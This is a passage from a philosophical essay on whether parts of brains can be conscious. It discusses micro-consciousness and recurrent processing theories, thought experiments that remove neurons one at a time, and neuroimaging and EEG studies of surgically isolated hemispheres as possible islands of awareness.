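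### Micro-consciousnesses

Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels hold the strongest version of the building-block model. Different areas of the visual cortex specialize in different attributes, such as V4 in colour and V5 in motion. *Toward a theory of visual consciousness* (Zeki and Bartels, 1999) describes several such systems working in parallel, each with a series of stages, or nodes, that finish their tasks at different times. Zeki and Bartels propose that activity at a node is enough to produce a "micro-consciousness", an experience of the attribute that the node processes. Seeing a red ball roll past would then involve separate experiences of red, roundness and movement, and binding would join these experiences after they were already conscious.

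Part of their evidence comes from timing. *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* (Zeki, 2015) reviews experiments in which one half of a screen alternates between red and green while a checkerboard in the other half alternates, at the same rate, between moving up and moving down. The experimenters vary the delay between the two and ask volunteers which colour goes with which direction. The answers fit people perceiving colour about 80 milliseconds before motion. If they perceived both equally quickly, they would have agreed most when the two changed together. In similar experiments, colour was about 40 milliseconds ahead of form. Over these short intervals, people pair colours and directions that weren't on the screen at the same moment. Zeki concludes that no mechanism in the brain waits for all the systems to finish before joining their results.

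The lag does not appear in every task. Some researchers find no lag when they ask people which of two changes came first, but others find one. Zeki answers that if the lag depends on the task, the brain must still take different amounts of time for different tasks. He also cites experiments in which people's accuracy in reporting the colour of a stimulus was independent of their accuracy in reporting its form, even when they attended to both.

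According to *Quantized visual awareness*, Zeki and Bartels use clinical cases of achromatopsia and akinetopsia, a loss of motion vision, to argue that the brain produces the experiences of color and motion independently. *General and specific consciousness* adds that V5 responds more when people experience illusory motion or look at a still photograph of an object that is obviously moving. People with Riddoch syndrome, who have damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), are blind in part of the visual field but still consciously see fast movement there. So V5 can apparently support conscious vision without its main source of visual signals.

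All of these findings come from people who were awake, which is Searle's complaint about this kind of research in general. The timing experiments suggest that contents can arrive separately in someone who is already conscious, but this doesn't imply that one could arrive alone. The clinical cases suggest that a person needs V4 to see colour, but not that V4 would produce an experience of colour on its own. V5 activity alone may not even determine what kind of motion someone perceives. *General and specific consciousness* describes people blind from an early age who regained some sight as adults, and whose V5 responded to both moving sounds and moving objects.

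Bayne objects to micro-consciousnesses on the grounds that people don't seem to experience unbound features, such as a colour with no location or extent, or a movement that isn't the movement of anything. If perceptual features can become conscious only after the brain has bound them into objects, a node that processes a single feature can't produce an experience on its own. Bayne admits that the rule may have exceptions, such as smells and free-floating anxiety, but he thinks it covers most perceptual features. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* holds that people can be conscious of a diffuse colour without any form, but not of a form without some surface property, such as a colour, filling it in. If that is right, an isolated colour area is a more plausible candidate for having an experience than an isolated form area.

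### A visual area on its own

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has a less radical theory that also bears on isolated brain areas. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep through the visual cortex from lower areas to higher ones. The higher areas then send signals back, and the two levels continue to influence each other. Lamme holds that this exchange, called recurrent processing, gives rise to visual experience and can be confined to the visual cortex. If so, a piece of visual cortex with its loops intact might have visual experiences without the areas involved in attention, memory or speech.

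Recurrence alone can't be enough for experience. Two model neurons that excite each other form a loop, and few people would say they have an experience. The theory therefore needs a further condition on the size or kind of loop, and whether an isolated area meets it would depend on what the condition is.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued against theories of this type in 2011 with a thought experiment they called the "perfect experiment". They imagined a patient whose colour area still receives its normal inputs and processes them normally, but is disconnected from the areas that carry out higher functions. If local processing is sufficient for experience, the patient experiences colour. But the patient would deny seeing any colour, and nothing else the patient did would reveal the experience either. Cohen and Dennett concluded that no observation could confirm or refute a theory that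 separates experience from function in this way, and that such theories are therefore outside science.

The disconnected colour area is in much the same position as Chalmers's dangling circuit. Chalmers didn't ask whether that circuit has any experience of its own. Cohen and Dennett do ask this about the colour area, and they answer that there is nothing to find out. A copy running on a laboratory bench would be even harder to investigate, because there would be no patient to deny the experience.

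In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, Lamme had already rejected the objection's assumption that reports are the gold standard neural findings have to fit. He argued that researchers should put neural and behavioural measures on an equal footing, so the patient's denial would count as evidence, but strong enough neural evidence could outweigh it. Lamme and Johannes Fahrenfort also replied directly in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012), insisting that a science of consciousness should explain phenomenology, which is what experience is like for whoever has it.

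This reply works only if researchers can first establish a neural sign of experience in people who report what they see, and then justify applying it to areas that can't report anything. Block (2007) calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. To decide whether unreportable representations are conscious, scientists seem to need to know already whether the machinery of reporting is part of consciousness. Block hopes to escape this circle by asking which view best explains the psychological and neural evidence together. That method could favour a theory that the perfect experiment can't test directly, just as scientists accept other claims about things they can't observe. Cohen and Dennett would answer that such reasoning can't make up for the lack of a possible test. When Cohen began a two-year project on the issue in 2022, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can consciousness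 be separated from function in the brain?* described a debate that had lasted decades and produced hundreds of papers.

### Core and total realizers

Block thinks experience can go beyond what a person can report, but he doesn't think a visual area would be conscious by itself. He writes that he has never heard anyone claim that the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, would produce an experience of a face, or any experience at all, if it were kept alive in a bottle and activated.

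Block explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. The total realizer of a state includes everything needed to guarantee that the state occurs. The core realizer is the part that distinguishes this state from others of the same general kind. In a burglar alarm, for example, the core realizer of being triggered might be a closed relay in the control box. The total realizer would also include the wiring and power supply that make a closed relay sound the siren. If someone removes the relay and closes it on a workbench, the alarm isn't triggered. In Block's terms, activity in the fusiform face area may be the core neural basis of seeing a face, because it makes the difference between seeing a face and seeing a house. The total neural basis would also include whatever else is needed to guarantee the experience.

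Many experiments in vision science are designed to find cores. They look for differences in a person's brain between seeing a stimulus and either missing it or seeing a different one. This comparison leaves out any condition present in both cases, even an essential one. A copy of only what these experiments identify might therefore never be conscious on its own.

What an isolated copy would experience depends on what the rest of the total realizer does. It might only keep the core running, for example by supplying oxygen or the chemical signals from the brainstem that keep the cortex responsive. An engineer could then provide substitutes, and the copy of the core would have the experience that Lamme's theory predicts. But the rest might be part of what makes the state conscious. If a holist or a workspace theorist is right, the copy would need either the rest of the original pattern or some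 other whole to belong to. A theorist who accepts Dennett's idea of fame might take an intermediate position. If influence on other processes is what matters, connecting the area to a simple memory and a simple decision system would give it some influence, and perhaps a marginal experience.

Organizational invariance applies to a copy of the total realizer if the total realizer is itself a conscious system, but it doesn't support any inference from the core alone.

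### Removing neurons one at a time

Suppose that a surgeon removes neurons one by one from a conscious brain, instead of copying one area of it, and the remaining neurons keep functioning as well as they can. The intact brain has a full human experience and an empty skull has none, so experience has to change and then end somewhere in between.

The Fading Qualia argument can't be adapted to this series, because abilities would decline along with experience, as they do in the sleeper and the dog, and nobody need be as badly wrong about their own experience as Joe is. Chalmers gives another example in which experience could fade without such an error, the evolutionary line traced back from people to trilobites. He concludes that nothing fades in the replacement series, but that conclusion can't be drawn here, because the last brain in this series has no neurons left.

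The effect of removing neurons depends heavily on the order. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and people born without one are conscious, while a small injury to the upper brainstem can cause a coma. A surgeon could therefore remove most of the neurons without drastically affecting consciousness, or end consciousness almost at once by starting with the upper brainstem. Removing the visual areas first would leave an experience with fewer contents, like that of someone blinded by damage to the cortex. Removing neurons at random would weaken everything together, and people who believe in degrees of consciousness might call this a lower degree.

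#### A sharp threshold

Experience might stop at a single step. Chalmers rejects this for the replacement series because it would require a discontinuity in the laws that connect the physical world with experience. Mogensen also quotes Chalmers's remark that there is "something odd" about a system with n elements being unable to be conscious when one with n + 1 could be.

In the removal series, a sharp change is much easier to explain, because the activity of the remaining neurons can collapse. Suppose 61 model neurons are all connected to one another, and each fires at the next tick exactly when at least 60 others are firing now. If all 61 start firing, they continue indefinitely. Removing one leaves each of the others with only 59 firing neighbours, so the whole group is silent at the next tick. An experience that depended on this activity would end with it, even if the law connecting activity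 to experience were smooth. This can't happen when chips replace neurons, because the chips keep all the activity going.

Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) have defended sudden disappearance in the replacement series with a similar mechanism. Mogensen reports their equation for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain, on a scale that must include negative values for the mechanism to work. If L is 0, H can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, that stable value drops only to about 0.71. Below −0.25, the only stable value of H is 0, so one more small loss of neurons makes H fall to 0. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way to 0, so there is no real jump, and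 that the equation alone doesn't determine how fast H falls.

Chalmers's first objection has less force against a removal series. Networks of neurons behave nonlinearly, so the equation could describe their activity, and the vividness of experience could follow that activity. A brief period of faint experience would not be a problem either, because the person's abilities would be collapsing at the same time. But there is no reason to expect such a collapse for every order of removal. Large networks of real neurons usually tolerate the loss of one cell with almost no change in their activity. If experience ended when one such cell was removed, the objection would apply in full.

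#### Gradual loss

Experience might instead fade gradually, as contents disappear or sensations become fainter. This fits many kinds of brain damage. Gradual loss suggests that the smaller a copy of part of a brain is, the poorer its experience would be, at least roughly.

Gradual fading doesn't explain the end of the series, though. A very faint experience is still an experience, and the brain without neurons has none. Mogensen notes that by allowing consciousness to fade to nothing, Chalmers seems to concede that some small change, perhaps the replacement of one neuron, could take a system from a badly degraded experience to none. That change would barely affect what the system feels, but it would still end its experience. Someone who finds even that unacceptable can say that some experience remains as long as any neurons do, which moves toward panpsychism, the view that consciousness is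 present even in very simple things.

#### A vague boundary

The remaining possibility is that, for a range of brains, there is no definite answer to whether they have any experience. Mogensen uses this idea against Chalmers's replacement argument. On some biological theories, the vivid experience of the basketball game is a particular brain-wide pattern of activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point it is no longer clear whether there is a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of somebody else.

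So Joe never has a faded experience. In the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. It is therefore indeterminate whether he has any experience, so he isn't a definitely conscious person who is wildly mistaken about what he feels. He may wrongly believe that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't think this violates any observed regularity, because there are no uncontroversial borderline cases to observe.

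To avoid a sudden disappearance, Mogensen relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. Suppose a system counts as a brain if enough of it is neural tissue, and ordinary usage allows any cut-off between 40 and 60 per cent. On this theory, a claim is true only if it is true for every allowed cut-off. The experience disappears at some step whichever cut-off we use, so it is true that there is such a step. But the step differs between cut-offs, so it isn't true of any particular step that the experience disappears there. If we give all the cut-offs equal weight, the experience is present on three quarters of them at 55 per cent neural tissue, and on only a quarter at 45 per cent. The claim that the person has the experience becomes gradually less true, although the experience itself never becomes fainter.

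Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, a single replacement would end a vivid experience. Mogensen thinks this is less strange than it sounds. If someone repeatedly writes the same sentence about bright yellow socks in pencil, pressing more lightly each time, the writing becomes fainter, but every legible copy describes equally bright socks, until there is no sentence. Similarly, the brain activity that carries an experience could degrade while what the person experiences stayed the same.

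Mogensen's reply also needs holism. Suppose the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. If the other neurons could support experiences on their own, Joe would definitely have experience without vision and not know it, and Chalmers's argument would work again. Neural holism blocks this because the non-visual activity is conscious only as part of a pattern that still includes vision. Mogensen considers whether holism absurdly implies that people blind from cortical damage have no non-visual experience. He answers that their remaining neurons form a complete pattern of brain activity that lacks visual information. Joe's pattern still contains that information, and the only doubt is about the material that carries it.

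Because of this difference, his argument doesn't carry over unchanged to the removal series. Everything that remains after a removal is neural tissue, so its activity is clearly brain activity. The pattern also changes as neurons disappear, so the surviving brain can definitely have a different experience, as a blind person's does. A vague boundary would have to come from somewhere else, such as the organization itself. Perhaps the remaining neurons integrate information from too few sources for their activity to be clearly a whole, but from too many for it to be clearly disconnected processing. Mogensen mentions a similar suggestion by Peter Carruthers, who identifies consciousness with global broadcasting and argues that it may be indeterminate whether a given animal has the right architecture for it. The same could be true of a piece of cortex running alone, whether it is made of neurons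 or silicon.

Chalmers, Searle and several other philosophers have the intuition that there can't be borderline cases of consciousness, because there must either be something it is like to be a system or not. Mogensen replies that there are few explicit arguments for this, and that these face serious challenges. He also argues that nervous systems evolved in small steps from organisms that had none, and that it seems incredible that one of those steps separated conscious life from unconscious life. He thinks that rejecting borderline cases then leaves only the extreme views that everything is conscious or that nothing is.

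## What do surgically disconnected hemispheres show?

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing half of a patient's cortex, or by disconnecting it from the rest of the nervous system and leaving it in the skull. These operations provide evidence about how losing a very large part of the brain affects a person's experience, and about whether a large part could have experiences when it runs alone. Patients can describe life with one working hemisphere, but the disconnected half can't answer questions, so researchers study it with scanners and electrodes.

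### Removing, isolating and silencing a hemisphere

Hemispherectomy and hemispherotomy both treat drug-resistant seizures that start in one damaged hemisphere. The damage may come from a stroke around the time of birth, malformed cortex, or Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere. In a hemispherectomy, the surgeon disconnects and removes the hemisphere. In a hemispherotomy, the surgeon cuts the fibres that link it to the brainstem, the other hemisphere and the thalamus (a deep brain structure that relays most sensory signals to the cortex), but leaves it in place with its blood supply. Doctors don't always use these names strictly. In a "functional hemispherectomy", for example, the surgeon disconnects the hemisphere but removes only some of the tissue.

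Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* that surgeons now prefer hemispherotomy because it has fewer complications. The isolation isn't always total. In some patients, the olfactory bulb, which processes smell, can still send signals to the isolated cortex. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) also mention possible remaining links through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*

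Surgeons have used the Wada test to find out which hemisphere a patient relies on for speech and memory. A doctor injects a short-acting anaesthetic into the artery that supplies most of one hemisphere, then tests the patient during the few minutes when only the other hemisphere is working normally.

Split-brain surgery, or callosotomy, cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere stays connected to the thalamus and brainstem, and through them to the senses and muscles, so researchers can test both.

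| Procedure | Condition of the affected half | Connections it keeps | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemispherectomy | Removed | None | Permanent |
| Hemispherotomy | Alive, with a blood supply | Those inside the hemisphere, and sometimes a few stray links outside it | Permanent |
| Wada test | Anaesthetized | All | Minutes |
| Split-brain surgery | Working | All except those through the corpus callosum | Permanent |

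### The half that stays connected

People with one working hemisphere are plainly conscious. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) studied six adults aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of 3 months and 11 years. Four had lost the right hemisphere and two the left. They scored from 91 to 118 on a verbal scale with a population average of 100. All six were below average in perceptual reasoning, with scores from 72 to 95. Kliemann said in Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections* that they have challenges but are "still remarkably high functioning".

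Her team scanned them with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The participants had no task. Researchers use resting scans like this to measure functional connectivity, which is how strongly the signals of different regions rise and fall together. In healthy people, the regions fall into a few standard networks. Kliemann and colleagues divided the surviving hemisphere into 200 areas belonging to seven networks and compared it with single hemispheres from six matched controls and from a public dataset of 1,482 people.

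Correlations within each network were normal, but correlations between networks were unusually high, above the 95th percentile of the large dataset in four of the six patients and above the 90th in a fifth patient. Negative correlations, in which one group of networks tends to be active when another is quiet, were much weaker in the patients than in healthy brains. The patterns were stable enough that the researchers could match five of the six patients' second scans to their first.

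These six people were high-functioning, and outcomes in a broader group of patients are less impressive. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, give full-scale IQs for 22 people who had a hemispherotomy, ranging from 47 to 102 with a median of 77. Most of these patients had had epilepsy and a large brain lesion since early childhood, so the scores don't measure the effect of the surgery. There is no reason to doubt that the lowest scorers are conscious. Surgery in adulthood can turn out well too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a hemispherectomy that followed a massive stroke. As in Kliemann's patients, correlations between all seven networks were raised in his remaining hemisphere.

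These cases, together with studies of patients during the Wada test, are strong evidence that one connected hemisphere is enough for consciousness. The patients seem to lose some contents of experience rather than consciousness itself. For instance, the two boys whom Blauwblomme and colleagues studied were blind in half of the visual field and weak on one side of the body, but they walked, ran and drew, and the older one attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The evidence comes from what the patients say and do, because organizational invariance implies nothing about a brain that has lost half its cortex. The next section discusses whether the surviving half was already conscious in its own right before the operation.

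### Islands of awareness

A surgically disconnected hemisphere can't produce speech or movement. Bayne, Seth and Massimini ask whether it could be an "island of awareness", which they define as a conscious stream that sensory input doesn't shape and motor output can't express.

They approach the idea through less extreme cases. People who go blind still have visual dreams and hallucinations. Patients with locked-in syndrome lose nearly all movement but remain fully conscious. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, can cause complete paralysis and damage so many sensory nerves that the patient appears brain-dead. Some patients who recover remember having been vividly conscious. A person under ketamine may have intense experiences while not responding to surgery. So consciousness can survive a great loss of input and output. But these patients all have a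 working thalamus and brainstem, and most could report their experiences later. An isolated hemisphere has lost its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, and no later report is possible.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether islands can exist. Externalists think the physical basis of consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings, which would make islands impossible. In global workspace theory, consciousness requires activity to spread suddenly across parietal and frontal circuits, and an isolated hemisphere contains both. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal power a system's parts have over one another, and predicts that an isolated piece of brain would be conscious to a degree that depends on that power.

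Whether an isolated hemisphere could be conscious depends largely on what the structures below the cortex contribute. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possible roles. A subcortical structure might be a causal enabling factor, as lightning is when it starts a forest fire that a dropped cigarette could also have started. In that case, an engineer could in principle replace the missing signals with electrical or chemical stimulation, and the cortex alone might be conscious. Or the structure might be a constituent of the physical basis of consciousness, in which case no intervention could make an isolated hemisphere conscious. Bayne and colleagues suggest that different structures could play different roles. The same uncertainty arises for a copy of Block's core realizer.

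### Networks in the isolated half

Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after a right hemispherotomy. One, who had Rasmussen's encephalitis, had surgery at 14. The other, born with an abnormally enlarged hemisphere, had surgery at 2. The researchers began with ten operations but could not include most of the patients, mainly because of movement in the scanner, continuing seizures in the isolated hemisphere and behavioural problems.

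Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was about 37 per cent of the control average in the older boy and 76 per cent in the younger. The correlation between the two hemispheres' signals was close to zero (0.09 and 0.03), compared with medians of 0.50 and 0.75 in controls of similar age. But the researchers still found the standard networks inside the isolated hemisphere, including those for vision, hearing and movement.

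Studies of disconnected hemispheres have to account for blood flow, because the hemispheres share a circulation and fluctuations in blood can look like communication between neurons. In the younger boy, the isolated cortex seemed to be connected to the cerebellum, although the surgeon had cut every route between them. The apparent connection disappeared when the researchers subtracted the signal of the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein at the top of the head. Blood fluctuations might also explain an earlier finding, which Bayne and colleagues call surprising, that a child's disconnected left hemisphere seemed to respond during tasks.

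To estimate the level of consciousness, the team used a classifier trained to distinguish 26 patients in a minimally conscious state from 19 unresponsive patients by their fMRI connectivity. They applied it only to the older boy. It gave his connected hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group, and his isolated hemisphere 0.65. These numbers are hard to interpret because the classifier was trained on adults with severe brain damage and had no category for healthy, awake people. As a result, it classified a boy who was doing well at school as almost certainly minimally conscious. Blauwblomme and colleagues describe the isolated hemisphere as closer to the unresponsive patients, while Colombo and colleagues, summarizing the same result, group it with the minimally conscious ones. The team treats the classification as only indicative, and it can hardly be more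 than that with one patient.

Bauer and colleagues studied a larger group, 26 people who had a hemispherotomy in Bonn and 24 healthy controls. They focused on the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people remember, anticipate or daydream. They measured how the signal at the network's peak, near the midline at the back of the brain, correlated with the rest of the cortex. They could do this for the isolated hemisphere in only eight patients, because in the others the original lesion had damaged too much of the network.

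In those eight, the peak region still correlated positively with the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the network, and positive correlations within the network did not differ significantly from those of controls. Negative correlations with regions outside the network were significantly weaker than in controls. Two patients had scans from before the operation. In both, a single network spanning the two hemispheres had split into two after surgery, although in one patient the isolated network had lost its link to the prefrontal cortex by five months after the operation.

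Eight patients are too few to show that the isolated networks are normal, since a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The researchers also had to smooth the images, so some signal near the midline may have leaked from the connected half. According to a conference abstract, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, the isolated half had lower correlations within networks and higher correlations between networks than controls did.

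Bauer and colleagues regard activity in the default-mode network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so on their reading the isolated half meets one necessary condition. They add that if it is conscious, its level of consciousness may be reduced, because unconscious patients also lose the negative correlations. That second inference looks weak given Kliemann's results. Her patients held conversations even though their one hemisphere had weaker negative correlations and stronger correlations between networks.

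### Slow waves

Colombo and colleagues, who include Bayne, Seth and Massimini, used routine electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, from ten awake children. Surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and only the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one side in the other three. Each child's first recording was made up to a year before surgery, at age 2 to 11, and the second 7 to 35 months after surgery. A neurologist excluded every stretch that contained epileptic discharges, leaving an average of about seven minutes per recording.

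The researchers measured the power of the slowest waves, from 0.5 to 2 cycles per second, and a quantity called the spectral exponent. EEG power falls as frequency rises, roughly according to

log P(f) = a + b log f

where P(f) is the power at frequency f and b is the exponent. If b is −1, power at 1 cycle per second is ten times the power at 10 cycles per second. If b is −3, it is a thousand times as great. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates. Multiplying the whole signal by a constant changes a but not b, which is useful here because a shrunken hemisphere may give a weaker signal. The exponent also becomes more negative in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in the vegetative state.

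After surgery, slow-wave power rose and the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The opposite side didn't change significantly. The team compared these values with recordings of 44 healthy children during naps. Before surgery, the diseased cortex was already somewhat slow, with values between those for waking and N1, the lightest stage of non-REM sleep. Afterward, its values were between those for N2 and N3, the deepest stage, although the children were awake and sometimes watching cartoons.

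The EEG study *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* found that cutting the corpus callosum doesn't make one hemisphere sleep by itself, although slow waves cross between the hemispheres much less often in sleeping split-brain patients. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex slows down mainly because it has lost its subcortical input. Bayne and colleagues cite supporting evidence from animals, in which researchers undercut slabs of cortex to isolate them. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres was active only sporadically, about once every 10 to 30 seconds, while one of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a regular slow oscillation of about one cycle per second. Cortex may produce slow waves when nothing else drives it.

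However, the isolated cortex isn't in ordinary sleep. It lacked sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's. The team had no recordings of these children asleep, so it couldn't tell whether the isolated cortex has any daily cycle of its own.

Even if the hemisphere had experiences of its own while it was connected, organizational invariance gives no reason to think that it kept them after it was isolated. The surgeon leaves much of its internal wiring in place, and in the two boys the major bundles within the hemisphere were untouched. But these recordings show that, without its boundary signals, the hemisphere has gone into a different state, like the copy of A and B with C held at 0.

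### What the markers can establish

The fMRI results seem to support awareness and the EEG results seem to count against it, but both could be accurate for the same hemisphere. Bauer and colleagues analysed only fluctuations lasting about 12 seconds to two minutes. Correlations on that scale reflect which regions are connected by fibres, many of which the operation spares. During a slow wave, cortical neurons fall silent together for a fraction of a second, which interrupts the exchanges between regions that many researchers think consciousness needs. A correlation measured over minutes could survive these interruptions. In ordinary deep sleep, people can have default-mode networks and slow waves at the same time.

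A preserved network is therefore probably weak evidence of awareness. Colombo and colleagues cite studies that found such networks in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, and others that found them disrupted in psychedelic states with vivid experiences. If the psychedelic findings are right, awareness doesn't require an intact default-mode network, as Bauer and colleagues assume it does. Bauer's team cites different studies, in which the network broke down under propofol and ketamine, so its link to awareness remains in dispute. At present, the fMRI findings establish only that the isolated tissue is alive and still organized.

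Slow waves are better evidence, because researchers have compared them with what people say on waking. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people reported no experience in about 70 per cent of cases during N3. The other 30 per cent matter too, but they don't imply a 30 per cent chance that the isolated cortex is dreaming, because sleepers have a connected thalamus and brainstem. Sleep studies have also linked large, steep slow waves, which probably reflect arousal from below the cortex, to reports of dreams, and small, shallow, local ones to reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated cortex resemble the small kind, and the cortex has lost its connection to the presumed source of the large ones.

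Some exceptions weaken the inference. People with the genetic disorder Angelman syndrome are awake and conscious despite very strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss local activity. In some sleepwalkers and people with similar disorders, electrodes inside the brain have detected small areas that are active as if awake while the scalp recording shows sleep. Colombo and colleagues had 19 electrodes over the whole head, and they describe their result as provisional support for absent or reduced awareness. That seems right to me, because the evidence makes awareness in the isolated half unlikely but doesn't exclude a small or occasional island of awareness.

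### Testing for an island

Bayne and colleagues propose a more direct test, the perturbational complexity index. A researcher stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse, records the response with EEG and calculates how hard the pattern is to compress. A response that is the same everywhere compresses easily, and so does one that stays in a single spot. The index is high when many regions respond and each responds differently. It detects consciousness in people who are dreaming or under ketamine, who can't respond at the time but can report their experiences afterward. Stimulating an isolated hemisphere might be dangerous in a brain prone to epilepsy, so researchers could measure the complexity of spontaneous EEG instead. Neither method would reveal what the experience was like. Bayne and colleagues consider decoding its contents from brain activity, as researchers have tried to do with dreams,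 but doubt that the mappings from healthy brains would apply.

In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020) object that a threshold is meaningful only for the kind of system it was calibrated on. A temperature of 40°C is a sign of illness in a woman but normal in a bird. Slices of cortex in a dish score about 0.2 on a version of the index, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person. To interpret that score, researchers would need some independent sign of whether the slice is conscious, and a true island can't give one.

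In their reply, *From Complexity to Consciousness*, Bayne and colleagues say that the slice scores come from a different technique at a different scale, so they can't be compared directly with human scores. They add that the same problem arises with animals, since scientists validate signs of animal consciousness by reference to people. They also reject the charge that the index reduces consciousness to one dimension, comparing it to crying, which is a sign of pain but not pain itself.

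The bird is a better objection to testing an organoid than to testing a hemisphere, because the hemisphere is human cortex, can be recorded with the same electrodes, and can be compared with the patient's other, conscious hemisphere. Disease and the missing thalamus still make that comparison imperfect. For patients whose olfactory pathway survives, Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether the isolated cortex distinguishes familiar smells from unfamiliar ones. This would be the closest we could come to asking the hemisphere a question, although a hemisphere that receives smells wouldn't strictly be an island, and its response might be unconscious.

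### Compared with an organoid or a circuit model

Unlike an organoid or a model of a cortical circuit, an isolated hemisphere has the layers, areas and long-range connections of a human cortex. Some patients were adults; the oldest of Bauer's had surgery at 49. The hemisphere also developed in a body, with senses that shaped its wiring, and was part of a conscious person's brain until the operation. Colombo and colleagues note that some arguments against consciousness in organoids therefore don't apply to it. For instance, the argument that consciousness requires a history of contact with the world would rule out an organoid but not an isolated hemisphere.

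If organizational invariance is true, the wiring matters in itself because it is part of the hemisphere's present organization. The history and the former membership matter only through the wiring and activity they left behind, so an exact copy built yesterday would have the same experiences, if any, as the original. Someone who thinks a past in the world is essential to consciousness would have to reject organizational invariance.

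The hemisphere also has disadvantages. It is diseased tissue that has suddenly lost its normal input, whereas an organoid grows as an undamaged whole, as Bayne and colleagues point out, and might develop its own kind of activity. An engineer can also give a circuit model a substitute for the missing signals. So the slow waves in isolated hemispheres don't show that every isolated piece of cortex must be unconscious. But they make it harder to assume that cortical wiring will produce waking activity by itself, since the wiring in these hemispheres did not, even though it had been part of a person's brain for years and in some cases had supported part of that person's sight or speech.

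## Is a part of a brain conscious while it belongs to the whole?

People who have had a hemisphere removed are conscious, so half of the cortex, together with the structures beneath it, can support experience. Before the operation, that half was part of a whole brain. If it was already conscious in its own right, the patient's head contained at least one subject besides the patient. The same question arises for any part of a brain that an engineer might copy.

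### Two premises

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the hypothesis that brains have subsystems with experiences of their own, which the person who talks and reports can't access. They set out an argument for it that they don't accept:

1. Some neural subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. If a neural subsystem would be conscious in isolation, then it is conscious even as part of a larger conscious system.
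3. So some neural subsystems are conscious.

Existing theories of consciousness offer some support for the first premise. In global workspace theory, for example, broadcasting makes a content conscious, and St. Jules has pointed out that a part of the brain can broadcast a content to all of its own subsystems without the content reaching the rest of the brain. Unless there is something special about reaching the whole brain, the part has a small workspace. Shulman argues that a human brain contains many subsystems at least as complex as an insect's brain, so anyone who thinks insects may be conscious should take the premise seriously.

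Block's story about the population of China supports the second premise. If functionalism is true, the country would have a mind, and the citizens presumably wouldn't lose consciousness while working the radios that sustained it, so one conscious being could be part of another.

The story shows at most that joining a larger mind doesn't always end a part's experience, but the premise implies that it never does. The citizens are also unusual parts, because each has a complete brain that they use for their own purposes as well as for working the radio. A patch of visual cortex only processes signals from the rest of the brain and sends signals back.

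### From a copy to its original

Organizational invariance supports the second premise better than Block's story does. If an exact copy of a brain region were conscious, the principle would imply that the region itself had the same experiences whenever it was in the corresponding states. Chalmers's formulation makes no exception for systems that belong to larger ones, so anyone who applies the principle to parts can't deny that the region has these experiences merely because it is part of a working brain.

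A copy's experience is evidence about the original region's present experience only if the copy receives the signals the original is receiving now. If the copy receives random noise and has something like a dream as a result, it doesn't follow that the original has an experience while its owner is looking at a face, because the original is then in quite different states.

The backup circuit in the Dancing Qualia argument meets this condition as long as its transducers stay attached. Someone who thinks the backup has its own experiences, but that the neural circuit lacks them because it contributes to a person's vision, has to restrict the principle to systems that aren't parts of conscious wholes.

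Chalmers's own arguments are compatible with such a restriction. He argues that if the principle were false, a rational person would be badly wrong about their own experience. A small circuit presumably has no beliefs about its experience, so if it lost its experience on joining a brain, nobody would be mistaken. But a hemisphere may be complex enough to have beliefs, and if someone attached it to a brain while keeping all its incoming signals the same, it would still judge that its experience hadn't changed. The case for applying the principle to parts therefore gets weaker as the parts get smaller.

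### Blackmon's argument

Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues from a different premise, that experience *supervenes* on intrinsic physical properties. This means that two things exactly alike in their intrinsic physical properties can't differ in their experiences. A property is intrinsic if a thing has it independently of its surroundings. Being round is intrinsic, unlike being three feet from a dog.

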